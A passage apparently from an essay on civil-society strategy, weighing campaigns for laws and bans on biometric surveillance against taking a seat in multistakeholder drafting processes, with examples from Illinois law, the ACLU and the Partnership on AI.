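Law gives campaigners a more durable result. Illinois passed its rule on consent in 2008, six years before the NTIA talks began. In 2021 a court approved Facebook's agreement to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that rule, a payment no voluntary code could have produced. Campaigners have since sought bans, for instance in the *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* (2021), which targets uses that enable mass or discriminatory surveillance.

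A demand for a ban suits this approach because people can understand it in a sentence. Few people will protest for a longer retention period for agents' reasoning traces. Somebody has to read the drafts and propose wording on such details, and a group that stays away leaves that work to the developers. The drafting may also continue without the group, as it did when Reporters Without Borders walked out of the European process.

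Some groups can draft while others campaign, or one group can do both. The ACLU took part in the NTIA talks, left them, campaigned against government use of facial recognition, and later joined a steering committee at the Partnership on AI. Outside pressure often makes a seat worth having. Many of the initiatives that MSI Integrity studied began only after campaigners had spent years exposing sweatshops and deforestation, and Philadelphia's residents won their changes by threatening a protest. A group that gives up campaigning in return for a seat risks losing the main reason others listened to it.
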